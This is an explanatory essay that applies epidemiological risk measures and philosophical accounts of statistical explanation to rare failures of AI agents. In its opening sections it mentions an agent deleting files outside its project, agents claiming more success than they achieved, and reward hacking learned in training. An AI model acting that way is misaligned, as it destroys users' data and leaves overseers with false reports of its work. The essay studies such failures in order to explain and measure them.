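# Explaining rare AI failures by the conditions that made them more likely

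## Risk factors, base rates and what there is to explain

Explaining a rare failure of an AI system usually means finding a condition that made the failure more likely without making it certain. Suppose an AI system deletes the wrong files, and investigators conclude that this happened because its task was impossible from the start. They then look at the thousands of other runs with impossible tasks and find that nearly all of them went well. The impossible task can therefore hardly be the whole explanation, but it seems wrong to say that it played no part.

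Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, have long faced the same puzzle. Most smokers do not die of lung cancer. Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease* (2001) reports that in a study of British civil servants, age, smoking and employment level together accounted for only 7% of the variation between individuals in lung cancer deaths. Yet 95% of those deaths were among smokers. Smoking is therefore a very good guide to which group the deaths will come from, even though it is a poor guide to which smokers will die.

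Epidemiologists call smoking a risk factor, and the term also applies to AI. A risk factor for an AI failure is a condition associated with a higher probability of that failure. Showing that the condition also causes the increase requires separate evidence.

A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, writes by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), drawing one at random according to those probabilities, and repeating. Two runs on the same input can therefore differ. The differences can build up when the model works as an agent, using tools such as a web browser or a command line to complete a task over many steps, because each step starts from where the last one ended. For this reason, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, recommends running every task several times.

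After a failure, investigators work mainly from the transcript, the stored record of a run, which contains the instructions, the model's reasoning, its actions and their results. The reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers, called its chain of thought, is useful evidence but may not fully explain why the model acted.

### Three questions about one failure

Someone who asks why an AI system failed may want to know why this particular run failed when similar runs did not, why any run failed at all, or why the failure rate is what it is. A good answer to one of these questions may be useless for another. If an agent wipes a customer's database in a month when the company ran it five million times, the number of runs may explain why some customer lost a database, but it doesn't explain why it happened to this particular customer.

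Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, separated the determinants of individual cases of a disease from the determinants of its incidence, meaning how often it occurs in a population. *Historical perspective*, an account of the epidemiologist Syme's teaching, makes much the same distinction and includes his observation that most research was about individuals. The distinction matters because the two sets of determinants can differ. Rose argued that if everyone in a population has the same exposure to something necessary for the disease, comparing the sick with the healthy will not detect it and will only identify people who are more susceptible.

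The closest counterpart in AI is probably training. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a higher score more frequent. A model may come out of this with a habit of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The habit is then present in every run of that model. An investigator who compares the model's failed runs with its successful ones may find the conditions that bring the habit out, but will not find the effect of training, because all the runs share the same training. To see that effect, the investigator has to compare the model with one that was trained differently.

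### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a coding agent 1,000,000 times. In 2% of the runs, the task is impossible as written, perhaps because two requirements contradict each other. A run counts as a failure if the agent deletes files outside its project. The probability of failure is 1 in 1,000 when the task is impossible and 1 in 50,000 when it is possible.

| | Runs | Expected failures | Probability of failure |
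|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | 20,000 | 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Possible task | 980,000 | 19.6 | 1 in 50,000 |
| All runs | 1,000,000 | 39.6 | about 1 in 25,000 |

The base rate is how often a failure occurs in a stated population, and across all runs it is 39.6 per million. A base rate means little without its reference class, the group of cases in which the probability is measured, because the same run can belong to several classes with different failure rates. A run with an impossible task belongs to the class of all runs, where the probability of failure is about 1 in 25,000, and to the class of runs with impossible tasks, where it is 1 in 1,000.

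The risk ratio is the probability of failure with the factor present divided by the probability without it. Here it is 0.001 / 0.00002 = 50, which is very large. Yet 19,980 of the 20,000 runs with impossible tasks (99.9%) do not fail, and about half of all failures happen on possible tasks. These figures are consistent because a small probability can be multiplied by fifty and still be small, and when a factor is rare, the far more numerous runs without it can still produce many of the failures.

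The impossible tasks, and how common they are, explain a good part of the failure rate. If their share rose from 2% to 4%, the company would expect 59.2 failures per million instead of 39.6, even with no change in the agent. The impossible tasks explain less about why a particular run failed. Having an impossible task distinguishes a failed run from the runs with possible ones, but not from the 19,980 runs that also had impossible tasks and went well. Other conditions might distinguish it from those, or the difference might lie only in which tokens were sampled. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) study this second possibility in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* by holding the input fixed and estimating how probable a rare event is across everything the model might write in response. In their tests on two small models, some of the events had probabilities as low as one in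 a billion. Where two runs differ only in the sampled tokens, there may be no further condition to find, and philosophers disagree about whether an improbable outcome of that kind has an explanation.

### How much the factor adds

A risk ratio of 50 could mean 50 failures in 100 runs against 1 in 100, or 50 in a billion against 1 in a billion. These cases differ in their risk difference, which is the probability of failure with the factor minus the probability without it. Here the risk difference is 0.001 − 0.00002 = 0.00098, or 98 extra failures for every 100,000 runs with an impossible task.

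Risk ratios and risk differences can rank the same factors in opposite orders. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment on 16 models that compared a plain task with matched versions, each with one hazard added. A boundary hazard raised the share of runs in which the agent wrote across a boundary from 0.5% to 24.5%. An authority hazard raised the share in which the agent claimed more success than it had achieved from 27.4% to 59.3%. The boundary hazard has a much larger ratio, about 49 against 2.2, but the authority hazard added more failures, about 32 per 100 runs against 24.

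Dividing the risk difference by the risk with the factor present gives the attributable fraction. If p₁ is the probability of failure with the factor and p₀ the probability without it, and RR is the risk ratio p₁/p₀, then

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − 1/RR = (RR − 1) / RR.

In the example this is 49/50 = 0.98. Counting failures gives the same result. At the ordinary rate of 1 in 50,000, the 20,000 runs with impossible tasks would have produced 0.4 failures. They produced 20, so 19.6 of the 20 are in excess. There is also a version for the whole population, which Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, defines as the overall risk minus the risk among the unexposed, divided by the overall risk. That comes to (39.6 − 20) / 39.6, or about 0.49. (The number of excess failures happens to equal the number of failures on possible tasks. This is an accident of the figures.)

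The figure of 0.98 is the share of those failures that the company would have avoided without impossible tasks only if the 20,000 runs, given possible tasks, would have failed at the same rate as the other 980,000. That is a causal assumption, and nothing in the table supports it. The impossible tasks might have come mostly from one careless customer whose files were also badly organised, in which case repairing the tasks would have removed only part of the extra risk.

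Levine adds that there must be an actual intervention that would lower the risk and change nothing else, a requirement people tend to overlook. Levine's example is obesity. Diet, gene therapy and liposuction might all remove the same weight but have quite different effects on mortality. Similarly, the company could rewrite its impossible tasks, screen them out, or tell the agent to stop and ask. All three would address the factor, but there is no reason to expect them to prevent the same number of failures.

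Even with the assumption in place, 0.98 measures only the excess failures, so it may understate how often the factor was involved. Some of the 0.4 failures that would have happened anyway may have been caused by the impossible task before another cause could produce them. *Causal models in epidemiology* credits Greenland and Robins with showing that the usual formulas generally underestimate the share of cases an exposure helped to cause, by an unknown amount. For the same reason, the fraction is not necessarily the probability that the exposure caused one person's illness. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes confusing the two as a common fallacy.

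### Many runs, and runs that fail together

Why some run failed is often the easiest of the three questions. If each run fails with probability p, it succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each run independently has a 0.1% chance of failing, 5,000 runs will produce five failures on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.3%. A tester who tried only 100 runs would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

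In practice p differs from one input to the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the corresponding formula, 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), which subtracts from 1 the product of each query's chance of passing without incident. They note that tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day, and that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. They therefore measured how the highest probabilities in a small sample grew with its size, and extrapolated. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is respectable for this kind of problem, but it also indicates how uncertain such estimates are.

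Both formulas assume that the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the probabilities for the rest. This assumption often looks poor for AI systems, because their runs share models, instructions and servers. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports an experiment in which two agents using the same model failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. They failed together on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. In some set-ups one agent handed its work to the other, so a failure could have spread, but the association also appeared when the agents worked separately, and it remained strong between models from different vendors. Presumably some missions were harder for all the agents. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a smaller effect among 48 versions of a program written by AI agents.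 At least two versions failed on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence.

A simple model from *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) helps to show what dependence does. With probability ρ all the agents share a single outcome, and otherwise they are independent. For n runs, the probability of at least one failure becomes

ρp + (1 − ρ)[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ].

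For the same 5,000 runs, the chance of at least one failure falls from 99.3% to 89% if ρ is 0.1, and to 50% if ρ is 0.5. The expected number of failures is still five, but more batches have no failures, and occasionally all 5,000 runs in a batch fail. Real dependence is rarely so all-or-nothing, but the chance of at least one failure should usually be lower when runs tend to fail together. A long record without failures is then weaker evidence of safety than the formula for independent runs implies, and a cluster of failures is a reason to look for something the runs had in common.

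### Whether the factor does anything

Investigators have several words for the conditions they find, and most of these words imply a causal claim. The proximate cause is the event or error closest in time to the failure, such as an agent's delete command. A root cause is the one underlying condition that an investigation singles out as the source. A contributing factor is a condition that, in the investigators' judgement, helped to bring about a particular failure, alone or with others. The International Civil Aviation Organization's rulebook, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), defines contributing factors as conditions, actions or events whose absence would have reduced the probability of the accident or the severity of its consequences. It defines causes separately, as whatever led to the accident. In *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations*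 (2023), the airline pilots' federation IFALPA asks investigators to stop using the word "causes" altogether, because the press reads little else and the public takes it for blame. ICAO's definition of a contributing factor concerns what would have happened without the condition, and a higher failure rate when the condition is present does not establish that.

The usual obstacle is confounding. *Clarifying questions about "risk factors"* (Schooling and Jones, 2018) gives the example of yellow fingers, which are more common among people with lung cancer because smoking causes both. Yellow fingers predict the disease, but cleaning them would not prevent it.

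The company in the example could easily find a factor that predicts deletions without causing them, as yellow fingers predict lung cancer. Suppose that 80% of the runs with impossible tasks last more than an hour, that only 10% of the others do, and that length has no effect on whether the agent deletes anything. There are then 114,000 long runs, with about 18 failures, and 886,000 short ones, with about 22. The risk ratio for long runs is roughly 6.5. An engineer who saw only this ratio might impose a one-hour limit, which by assumption would not prevent any deletions. Comparing long and short runs within each kind of task would reveal the mistake, because the ratio within each kind is 1.

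Such a comparison requires knowing what to hold constant, which the data alone cannot show. Schooling and Jones warn against holding too much constant. Alcohol may cause strokes partly by raising blood pressure, so a study that compares only people with equal blood pressure will miss part of alcohol's effect. Schooling and Jones also describe a useful check, which is to test whether the suspected factor "predicts" an outcome it could not affect. In observational studies, hormone replacement therapy appeared to protect women from heart disease, but also from accidents. The second result is implausible and suggests that the women who took the therapy differed in other ways. An investigator of AI failures could run a similar test.

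Deliberately changing the condition avoids many of these problems. If researchers add a hazard to a task and leave everything else as it was, any difference in failure rates over enough runs must come from the hazard, because it can't be standing in for the customer or the run length. The boundary and authority figures above are therefore better evidence than a difference of the same size found in ordinary use. Medical researchers can seldom repeat the same week with the same patient, but AI researchers can do something close to it by resampling from a stored transcript. They restart a model many times from one point in the transcript, often with one thing edited, and count how often each behavior occurs.

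Experiments that change one factor at a time still have trouble with interaction, where one factor's effect depends on whether another is present. Epidemiologists often describe this with Rothman's model of component causes, in which a disease occurs when every condition in a set is present. There may be many such sets, and the same condition may belong to several. The *Educational note* on types of causes gives the example of a heart attack in a younger woman, for which one set might include oral contraceptives and smoking. *Unraveling Causality* contrasts this model, which addresses why an effect happens, with the counterfactual model, which addresses what would happen if something were different.

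When risk factors interact, their attributable fractions can sum to more than 100%. If an agent deletes files only when the task is impossible and it also has access to a shared drive, removing either condition prevents every failure. Each condition therefore has an attributable fraction of 100%, and the two sum to 200%. Levine notes that fractions calculated separately for different exposures usually sum to more than 100%. So even if impossible tasks explain 60% of failures, other conditions can explain more than 40%.

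There is some evidence that hazards interact in AI agents. The experiment with matched tasks also included compound runs, which combined the hazards, and 18.9% of the failures in those runs occurred in none of the matching single-hazard runs. Some of these failures may have been absent from the single-hazard runs by chance, since researchers run each set-up only a few times. But tests that added only one hazard at a time would probably have missed a number of them.

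### Working back from the failures

Often nobody has counted the failures with and without a factor across every run. Investigators may have only a collection of failures and a general idea of how common the factor is. This is enough to recover the risk ratio. Yada (2017), in *Method to estimate relative risk using exposed proportion and case group data*, derives the formula. If c is the factor's share among failures and e its share among all runs, then

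RR = [c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − e) / e].

The first bracket is the odds that the factor was present in a failure. A common factor raises these odds even if it adds no risk, and the second bracket corrects for this. In the example, c is 20/39.6 and e is 0.02, which gives (20/19.6) × (0.98/0.02) = 50. Public health agencies routinely do calculations like this. *Application of the screening method for estimating COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness* describes its use in Germany, where c was the vaccinated share of infected people and e was the vaccinated share of the population.

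The risk ratio can't be calculated without the second share. Suppose investigators report only that half of all failures involved an impossible task. If 2% of runs have impossible tasks, the risk ratio is about 50. If half of them do, the ratio is 1 and the factor is irrelevant. If 80% do, runs with impossible tasks fail less often than runs with possible ones. Calculating the risk difference also requires the base rate, which the two shares don't provide.

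The estimate is also imprecise when there are few failures. For the example's 40 or so failures, Yada's formula for the confidence interval gives a 95% range of roughly 27 to 93, even if the company knows exactly how many of its tasks were impossible. The known failures also have to be a fair sample of those that occurred. If people are twice as likely to notice a deletion when the task was impossible, because somebody is already investigating why the job never finished, the calculation will give a ratio of 100.

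## Syphilis and paresis: can an improbable event be explained?

Much of the philosophical argument about explaining improbable events has been about paresis, a form of paralysis and dementia that syphilis can cause years after the infection. In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven pointed out that only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, but most of them never do. A doctor who knows only that a patient has untreated syphilis should therefore predict that the patient won't develop paresis. If the patient develops it anyway, the doctor will say it happened because of the syphilis. Scriven thought this was a perfectly good explanation, even though the same facts would have supported the opposite prediction.

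Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, puts the share of untreated syphilis patients who develop paresis at 25%. Suppose also that 1% of a population has untreated syphilis. The probability of paresis is then 0.25 for those people, 0 for everyone else and 0.0025 for the population as a whole. The risk ratio is infinite, because its denominator is zero, and the attributable fraction is 100%. The association could hardly be stronger, yet three quarters of untreated patients never develop paresis. Nobody doubts that syphilis is connected to paresis, so if untreated syphilis is a bad explanation of paresis, the low probability is presumably the reason.

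### The demand that the event was to be expected

Scriven was objecting to the leading account of explanation at the time, which Hempel later set out at length in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). Hempel treated an explanation as an argument whose premises are laws and particular facts and whose conclusion describes the event to be explained. In the simplest case, the premises guarantee the conclusion. An astronomer can deduce an eclipse from the laws of motion and the earlier positions of the sun, earth and moon, and the deduction explains the eclipse.

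Many laws only give probabilities, and for these Hempel proposed the inductive-statistical model. The example is a patient called John Jones, who recovers from a streptococcal infection after taking penicillin:

1. The probability of recovery from a severe streptococcal infection, given treatment with penicillin, is close to 1.
2. Jones had a severe streptococcal infection and received penicillin.
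3. Relative to 1 and 2, it was practically certain that Jones would recover.

The words "relative to 1 and 2" matter because other true premises can support the opposite conclusion. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, illustrates this with infectious mononucleosis, in which 99% of patients develop swollen lymph glands. If Jones catches it, a doctor can be almost sure the glands will swell. But suppose Jones has had the disease before without swelling, and 90% of such people have none the next time either. Then the doctor should expect no swelling. Hempel's solution was to require explanations to use the most specific class for which present knowledge gives a different probability. What counts as an explanation therefore depends on what people know at the time.

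The model rests on a more general condition. Hempel held that an acceptable answer to the question why an event X occurred "must offer information which shows that X was to be expected", either with certainty or with reasonably high probability. He thought that information could not show why X occurred if it gave no good grounds for believing that X occurred. So every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction if somebody had known its premises in time. Syphilis fails this test as an explanation of paresis, because 25% is not a high probability.

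Hempel accepted that result, replying to Scriven that paresis is such a rare consequence of syphilis that the infection can't explain it on its own. A condition may be necessary for an event without explaining it. Only people with a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but having a ticket doesn't explain why a man won first prize. Syphilis combined with other conditions might still explain paresis. Hempel made a similar suggestion about death from pneumonia, which most patients survive. If the pneumonia was very severe and the patient was old or weak, those facts together might make the death probable enough to explain.

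Another of Scriven's examples is closer to the work of accident investigators. A bridge collapses, and the only possible causes are an excessive load, external damage and metal fatigue. Inspectors rule out the first two and find signs of fatigue. They can conclude that fatigue caused the collapse and was severe enough to do so, but they could not have predicted the collapse, because it is their only evidence of how severe the fatigue was. Hempel agreed that explanations sometimes work like this, but replied that the inspectors could have predicted the collapse if they had somehow known the severity beforehand. His reply seems right, but it assumes that some hidden fact would have made the event probable, and there may be no such fact in a process governed by chance.

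### Chance processes with improbable outcomes

Jeffrey (1969), in *Statistical Explanation vs. Statistical Inference*, argued that explaining a chance event is usually not a matter of inference. People can understand only the process and the probabilities it follows, so "the explanation is the same no matter what the outcome". If paresis is a matter of chance, the doctor understands the patient who develops it as well as the three who don't.

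Jeffrey made an exception for "beautiful" cases, in which the probability is so close to 1 that people can treat the outcome as certain in any decision. He conceded in a footnote that this notion of practical certainty is problematic. If there were always a prize big enough to make a tiny chance of winning it worth having, no chance above zero would be negligible. He avoided this problem by assuming that there is an upper limit to how much a person can value a prize.

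Railton saw no reason for the exception. If a random process explains why a wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and 1 black stop landed on red, it would explain landing on black just as well. Under Hempel's demand, red has an explanation because it is highly probable, but the particular stop that produced it has none because its probability was only 1 in 100. This is even odder, because the wheel can only land on red by halting at a particular stop.

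Railton's own account is about radioactive decay. The nucleus of a uranium-238 atom may emit an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons) at any time. These atoms last about 6.5 billion years on average, so the chance that a given one will decay in the next year is roughly 1 in 6.5 billion. When one does decay, Railton explains it in four steps:

1. Derive from quantum theory a law that gives every undisturbed uranium-238 nucleus the probability 1 − e^(−λt) of decaying in any interval of length t, where λ is a constant for that kind of atom.
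2. Establish that this nucleus was uranium-238 and that nothing disturbed it.
3. Deduce that it had that probability of decaying.
4. Add that it did decay.

Railton's account describes a mechanism, in which the particle tunnels through an energy barrier that it could not have crossed under classical physics, and then adds that a small but real possibility came about. The account doesn't show that the decay had to happen or that anyone should have expected it, and Railton thinks it shouldn't, since neither was true. In his words, it explains why the decay "improbably took place, which is how it did". Its premises are simply true or false, so the explanation doesn't depend on what anyone knows.

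Railton's account applies only to processes that really are a matter of chance: "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance". Gamblers and actuaries use probabilities because they don't know the exact starting conditions, and probabilities of that kind play no part in producing the outcome. The 25% figure for paresis may well be similar. If some undiscovered feature of the patients determines who will develop it, then 25% is only an average of patients whose probability was 0 and patients whose probability was 1, and an explanation that gives every patient a 25% chance is false, not just incomplete. So whether Railton's account covers paresis depends on whether such a feature exists, which is a medical question.

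### Dividing a class until nothing relevant is left

High probability is also not enough for an explanation. In *Statistical Explanation*, Salmon (1971) points out that almost all colds clear up within a week of taking vitamin C, so Hempel's model would appear to let vitamin C explain why Jones got over a cold. But almost all colds clear up within a week anyway. Even certainty is not enough, because every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, but the pills are not the reason.

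What these examples lack is relevance. Writing P(A | C) for the probability of an outcome A within a reference class C, a factor D is statistically relevant to A within C if

P(A | C and D) ≠ P(A | C).

Vitamin C fails this condition because recovery is equally probable with and without it. The probability of paresis is 0.25 among people with untreated syphilis and 0.0025 in the population, so untreated syphilis meets the condition.

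On Salmon's account, we explain an event by dividing its reference class by relevant factors until no relevant division remains and the resulting classes are homogeneous. The divisions can't use irrelevant factors. They also can't use the outcome itself, since separating the patients who developed paresis from those who didn't would always succeed but explain nothing. According to current physics, the atoms of uranium-238 form a class that is homogeneous in fact. Salmon described people with untreated syphilis as only epistemically homogeneous, meaning that there may be another relevant factor but nobody knows what it is. Syphilis was therefore the best available explanation of paresis, and research might still improve on it. Salmon also allowed for practically homogeneous classes, where people know what else matters, such as exactly how someone tosses a coin, but would find it too much trouble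 to measure.

Salmon offered a measure of how much a division achieves. The degree of inhomogeneity of a class is four times the variance of its members' probabilities after a complete division. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Multiplying by four makes the scale run from 0 to 1.) If syphilis is the only relevant factor, the figure for the population above is

4 × [0.01 × (0.25 − 0.0025)² + 0.99 × (0 − 0.0025)²] ≈ 0.0025.

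If a further factor determined exactly which patients develop paresis, the figure would be about 0.01. By this measure, syphilis provides about a quarter of a complete explanation.

Relevance alone does not separate causes from symptoms. A sudden drop in a barometer makes a storm more probable but does not cause it. Salmon handled this with the idea of screening off. Once we know that atmospheric pressure has fallen over a wide area, the barometer reading makes no further difference to the probability of a storm. But if we know only the reading, learning the pressure does make a difference, because barometers can malfunction. The pressure therefore screens off the reading, so the reading is not part of the explanation. Railton thought that even the fall in pressure explains the storm poorly until somebody describes how falling pressure makes the weather worse.

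The most disputed part of Salmon's account is that a factor can help explain an event while making it less probable. Suppose a game uses two biased coins equally often. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, so the overall probability of heads is 50%. A toss comes up heads, and the player turns out to have used the coin biased towards tails. This information lowers the probability of heads from 50% to 10%. Salmon held that identifying the coin still explains the result, because an explanation assembles the factors relevant to an event and is not an argument that the event was going to happen.

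Salmon also considered whether counting more trials could save the requirement that an explanation make its event highly probable. As with failures over many runs, this explains why improbable outcomes sometimes occur, but not why one occurred on a particular trial. An alpha particle in a uranium nucleus strikes the barrier about 10²¹ times a second, with about a 1 in 10³⁸ chance of getting through each time. Given long enough, it will almost certainly escape, but we can say nothing about why the successful attempt succeeded beyond giving its tiny probability.

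### Factors that helped and factors that hindered

Salmon's account lists the factors that raised an event's probability together with those that lowered it. Paul Humphreys separated them in *The Chances of Explanation* (1989). His explanations have the form "the event occurred because of these factors, despite those". The "because" list must contain at least one factor, but the "despite" list may be empty.

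Humphreys gives the example of a patient who dies of bubonic plague after taking the antibiotic tetracycline. Untreated plague kills 50–90% of patients, and tetracycline reduces this to 5–10%. The patient died because of the infection, despite the tetracycline. Both are relevant in Salmon's sense, but saying that the patient died because of the tetracycline would be very misleading.

Humphreys deliberately left probabilities out of the form of explanation. The exact probability of an event depends on every factor that affects it, so an investigator who has missed one will probably state a false figure. But the claim that the plague contributed to the death will still be true if somebody discovers another contributing factor. Similarly, a doctor can say that a patient developed paresis because of untreated syphilis without knowing what else mattered or what the patient's chances were.

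The form does require each factor to change the probability in the stated direction. Humphreys wanted this to hold whatever the other circumstances, which is a strong condition. A medicine that helps most patients but harms those with an allergy fails this condition, unless we count taking it with the allergy and taking it without as separate factors.

### Does a larger probability explain better?

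Jeffrey (apart from the beautiful cases), Salmon and Railton all held that an improbable event can have as good an explanation as a probable one. Woodward, following Strevens (2000), calls this position egalitarian and Hempel's elitist. In *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?*, Strevens defends a moderate elitism, on which low probabilities do explain but high ones explain better. His evidence comes from statistical physics, where, on his reading, scientists past and present have not treated the size of a probability as irrelevant.

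In one earlier defence of the stricter view, Mellor (1976) argued that the only point of raising an event's probability is to help make that probability high. Mellor thought of probability as something like a degree of necessity, so that a probable event is close to one that had to happen. Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, replied that probability is not a degree of necessity in any sense that would be useful here.

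Elitism, the view that high probabilities explain better, is tempting because we prefer hypotheses that make the evidence probable, but that preference doesn't by itself support the view. In one of Salmon's own examples, somebody opens a thermos of cool water and finds an ice cube in it. The probability that the cube formed by itself, through a chance clustering of slow molecules, is minute. The probability of finding a cube is much larger if someone has recently put one in. Everyone prefers the second account because it is far more likely to be true. If the cube really had formed by itself, the story about someone adding it would explain nothing, however probable it made the cube.

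In *A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations*, Clatterbuck (2020) argues that biology is a better test than physics, and that biologists favoured theories that gave correct probabilities, whether or not those probabilities were high. Woodward draws a similar distinction between evidence and explanation. Getting exactly 700 heads in 1,000 tosses is good evidence that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, although even for such a coin the probability of exactly 700 heads is only 0.0275. A scientist choosing a statistical theory cares whether its probabilities are right.

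Woodward goes further and denies that a probability ever explains an individual event. On his view, quantum mechanics explains why a radium atom has a certain chance of decaying, but not why a particular atom decayed, even if the chance was very high. He still accepts that syphilis explains Jones's paresis, because Jones would not have developed paresis without it. The 25% figure is not part of that explanation.

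### Why this happened rather than that

Many philosophers who accept explanations of chance events add a restriction. David Lewis held in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. A chance event has a causal history, so we can explain why it happened, but according to Lewis we cannot explain why it happened rather than not. Explaining why one thing happened rather than another requires a fact about the actual history that would not have been part of the alternative's history. Lewis once visited Melbourne rather than Oxford because a university in Melbourne had invited him, and that invitation would presumably have played no part in a trip to Oxford. When a chance process could have gone either way, both outcomes share the same history up to the last moment, so there is no such fact.

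Christopher Hitchcock, in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism* (1999), replied that this asks too much. The question why E happened rather than F takes for granted that one of the two happened. Hitchcock therefore proposed that a factor D helps to answer it if D is relevant to E once that is taken as given:

P(E | D and (E or F)) ≠ P(E | E or F).

If E is paresis and F is no paresis, then "E or F" is certain, and the condition reduces to ordinary relevance, which syphilis satisfies. The condition can differ from ordinary relevance when there are other possibilities. Suppose a factor doubles a patient's chances of paresis and of blindness, each from 5% to 10%, and nobody gets both. The factor is relevant to paresis. But among patients who get one or the other, half get paresis whether or not the factor is present, so it doesn't help explain why a patient became paretic rather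 than blind.

Lewis and Hitchcock disagree about how much an explanation must show to answer a "rather than" question, but on both accounts the answer depends on the alternative. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen applied this idea to Scriven's example by imagining a mayor who develops paresis. Syphilis is a good answer if the question is why the mayor developed paresis when other people in the town did not, but not if the question is why the mayor developed it when the other members of the country club, who also had syphilis, did not.

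The same distinction applies to the sweepstakes. Buying a ticket explains why the winner won when people without tickets did not. This explanation seems empty because people want to know why the winner won when the other ticket holders did not, and in a fair draw nothing about the winner explains that. The example therefore supports Hempel's demand for high probability less than it first appears to.

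### Raising a probability and causing an event

A cause can make its effect less probable, contrary to the natural view that causes make their effects more probable. Patrick Suppes published a well-known example, due to Deborah Rosen, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Causality* (1970). A golfer's shot hits a branch and bounces off it into the hole. Hitting a branch makes a ball less likely to go in, but on this occasion the branch caused it to go in.

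One response is to describe the collision more precisely. Given the exact speed and angle at which the ball struck the branch, its chance of going in may have been very high. This response may not work for every improbable event. Salmon imagined a mixture of uranium-238 and polonium-214, which decays in a fraction of a second. If an atom decays and proves to be uranium, its decay was far less probable than that of an unspecified atom in the mixture, and there is no finer physical description that would raise the probability again. Humphreys' form has trouble with the golf ball too, since the branch lowered the probability and so belongs under "despite". Asking what would have happened without the branch gives a better answer, because the branch made the difference if the ball would otherwise have missed.

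Factors can also raise a probability without being causes, as the barometer does, and they can even appear to have the opposite of their real effect. Suppose a hospital treats 2,000 streptococcal infections, half of them severe, and gives penicillin mostly to the severe cases.

| | Recovered with penicillin | Recovered without penicillin |
|---|---|---|
| Severe infections | 720 of 900 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
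| Mild infections | 98 of 100 (98%) | 864 of 900 (96%) |
| All infections | 818 of 1,000 (81.8%) | 924 of 1,000 (92.4%) |

Patients who got penicillin recovered more often than those who didn't among both severe and mild cases, but less often overall. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, is an extreme form of confounding. It arises here because the patients who got penicillin were sicker to begin with.

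The obvious remedy is to compare only cases that are alike in other relevant ways. Nancy Cartwright, in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979), required a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every group whose members are alike in all the other causes of that effect. But we have to know the other causes before we can form the groups, so this test can't define causes by probabilities alone.

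Woodward concludes that causal claims are about interventions. An intervention on a factor is a change that affects the outcome only through that factor and is unrelated to the outcome's other causes. Tossing a coin to decide which patients get penicillin comes close to being an intervention. If the hospital did this for all 2,000 patients, it would expect 89% of those given penicillin to recover and 78% of the others. The difference between those rates shows the effect of penicillin, unlike the difference between 81.8% and 92.4%.

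An experiment of this kind still doesn't show what caused paresis in a particular patient. Woodward illustrates this by changing Scriven's example. Suppose that some other condition can also lead to paresis, with a probability of 0.1, and that adding untreated syphilis raises the probability to 0.35. Jones has both and develops paresis. Syphilis raised his risk, and the attributable fraction is about 71%. But Jones might have developed paresis without syphilis, so Woodward concludes that, without further information, nobody can say that syphilis caused this case. In the original example, it was easy to go from the general risk to the individual patient only because paresis had no other possible cause, but most failures have several possible causes.

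### Conditions that are sufficient together

J. L. Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) analysed causes without using probabilities. In his example, investigators say that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, because something else could have started one. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. But all these conditions together were sufficient, and without the short circuit the others would not have been. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result.

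This is close to Rothman's model of component causes in epidemiology, and it defines what it means for a factor to contribute to an event. It also explains how a factor can matter a great deal but rarely lead to the event, since the other factors in the set may rarely be present.

For paresis, the rest of the set is unknown. Salmon imagined that researchers might find a characteristic present in every untreated syphilis patient who develops paresis and in no other untreated patient. Syphilis and this characteristic would then be sufficient together, and syphilis would count as a cause under Mackie's analysis. If no such characteristic exists, and which patients develop paresis is a matter of chance, then syphilis belongs to no sufficient set. Syphilis would still seem to be a cause, so Mackie's condition is probably too strict for processes that really involve chance.

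It may also be too lenient, because a symptom can belong to a set of conditions sufficient for an event it doesn't cause. In *The Cement of the Universe* (1974), Mackie discussed factory hooters that sound in Manchester at five o'clock, just before workers in London go home. Combined with the condition that the hooters would sound only if it were five o'clock, their sounding is part of a set sufficient for the Londoners to leave. But the hooters don't cause the Londoners to leave, and the Londoners would still go home if the hooters were silenced.

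### What an explanation has to provide

The accounts partly conflict, but they also set different requirements, and an explanation can meet some of these without meeting the rest. Someone who calls an explanation inadequate should therefore be able to say which requirement it fails. The last column applies each requirement to the statement that a patient developed paresis because of untreated syphilis, assuming, as Scriven does, that paresis has no other cause.

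| Demand | What it requires | Syphilis and paresis |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | The stated conditions made the event highly probable. | Not met, since the probability was 25%. |
| Relevance | The factor changed the probability of the event, and no other known factor screens it off. | Met. |
| Completeness | No further relevant factor divides the cases. | Met only as far as anyone knows. |
| Mechanism | The account describes how the event came about, and any chance it relies on is real. | Not met by the bare statement. |
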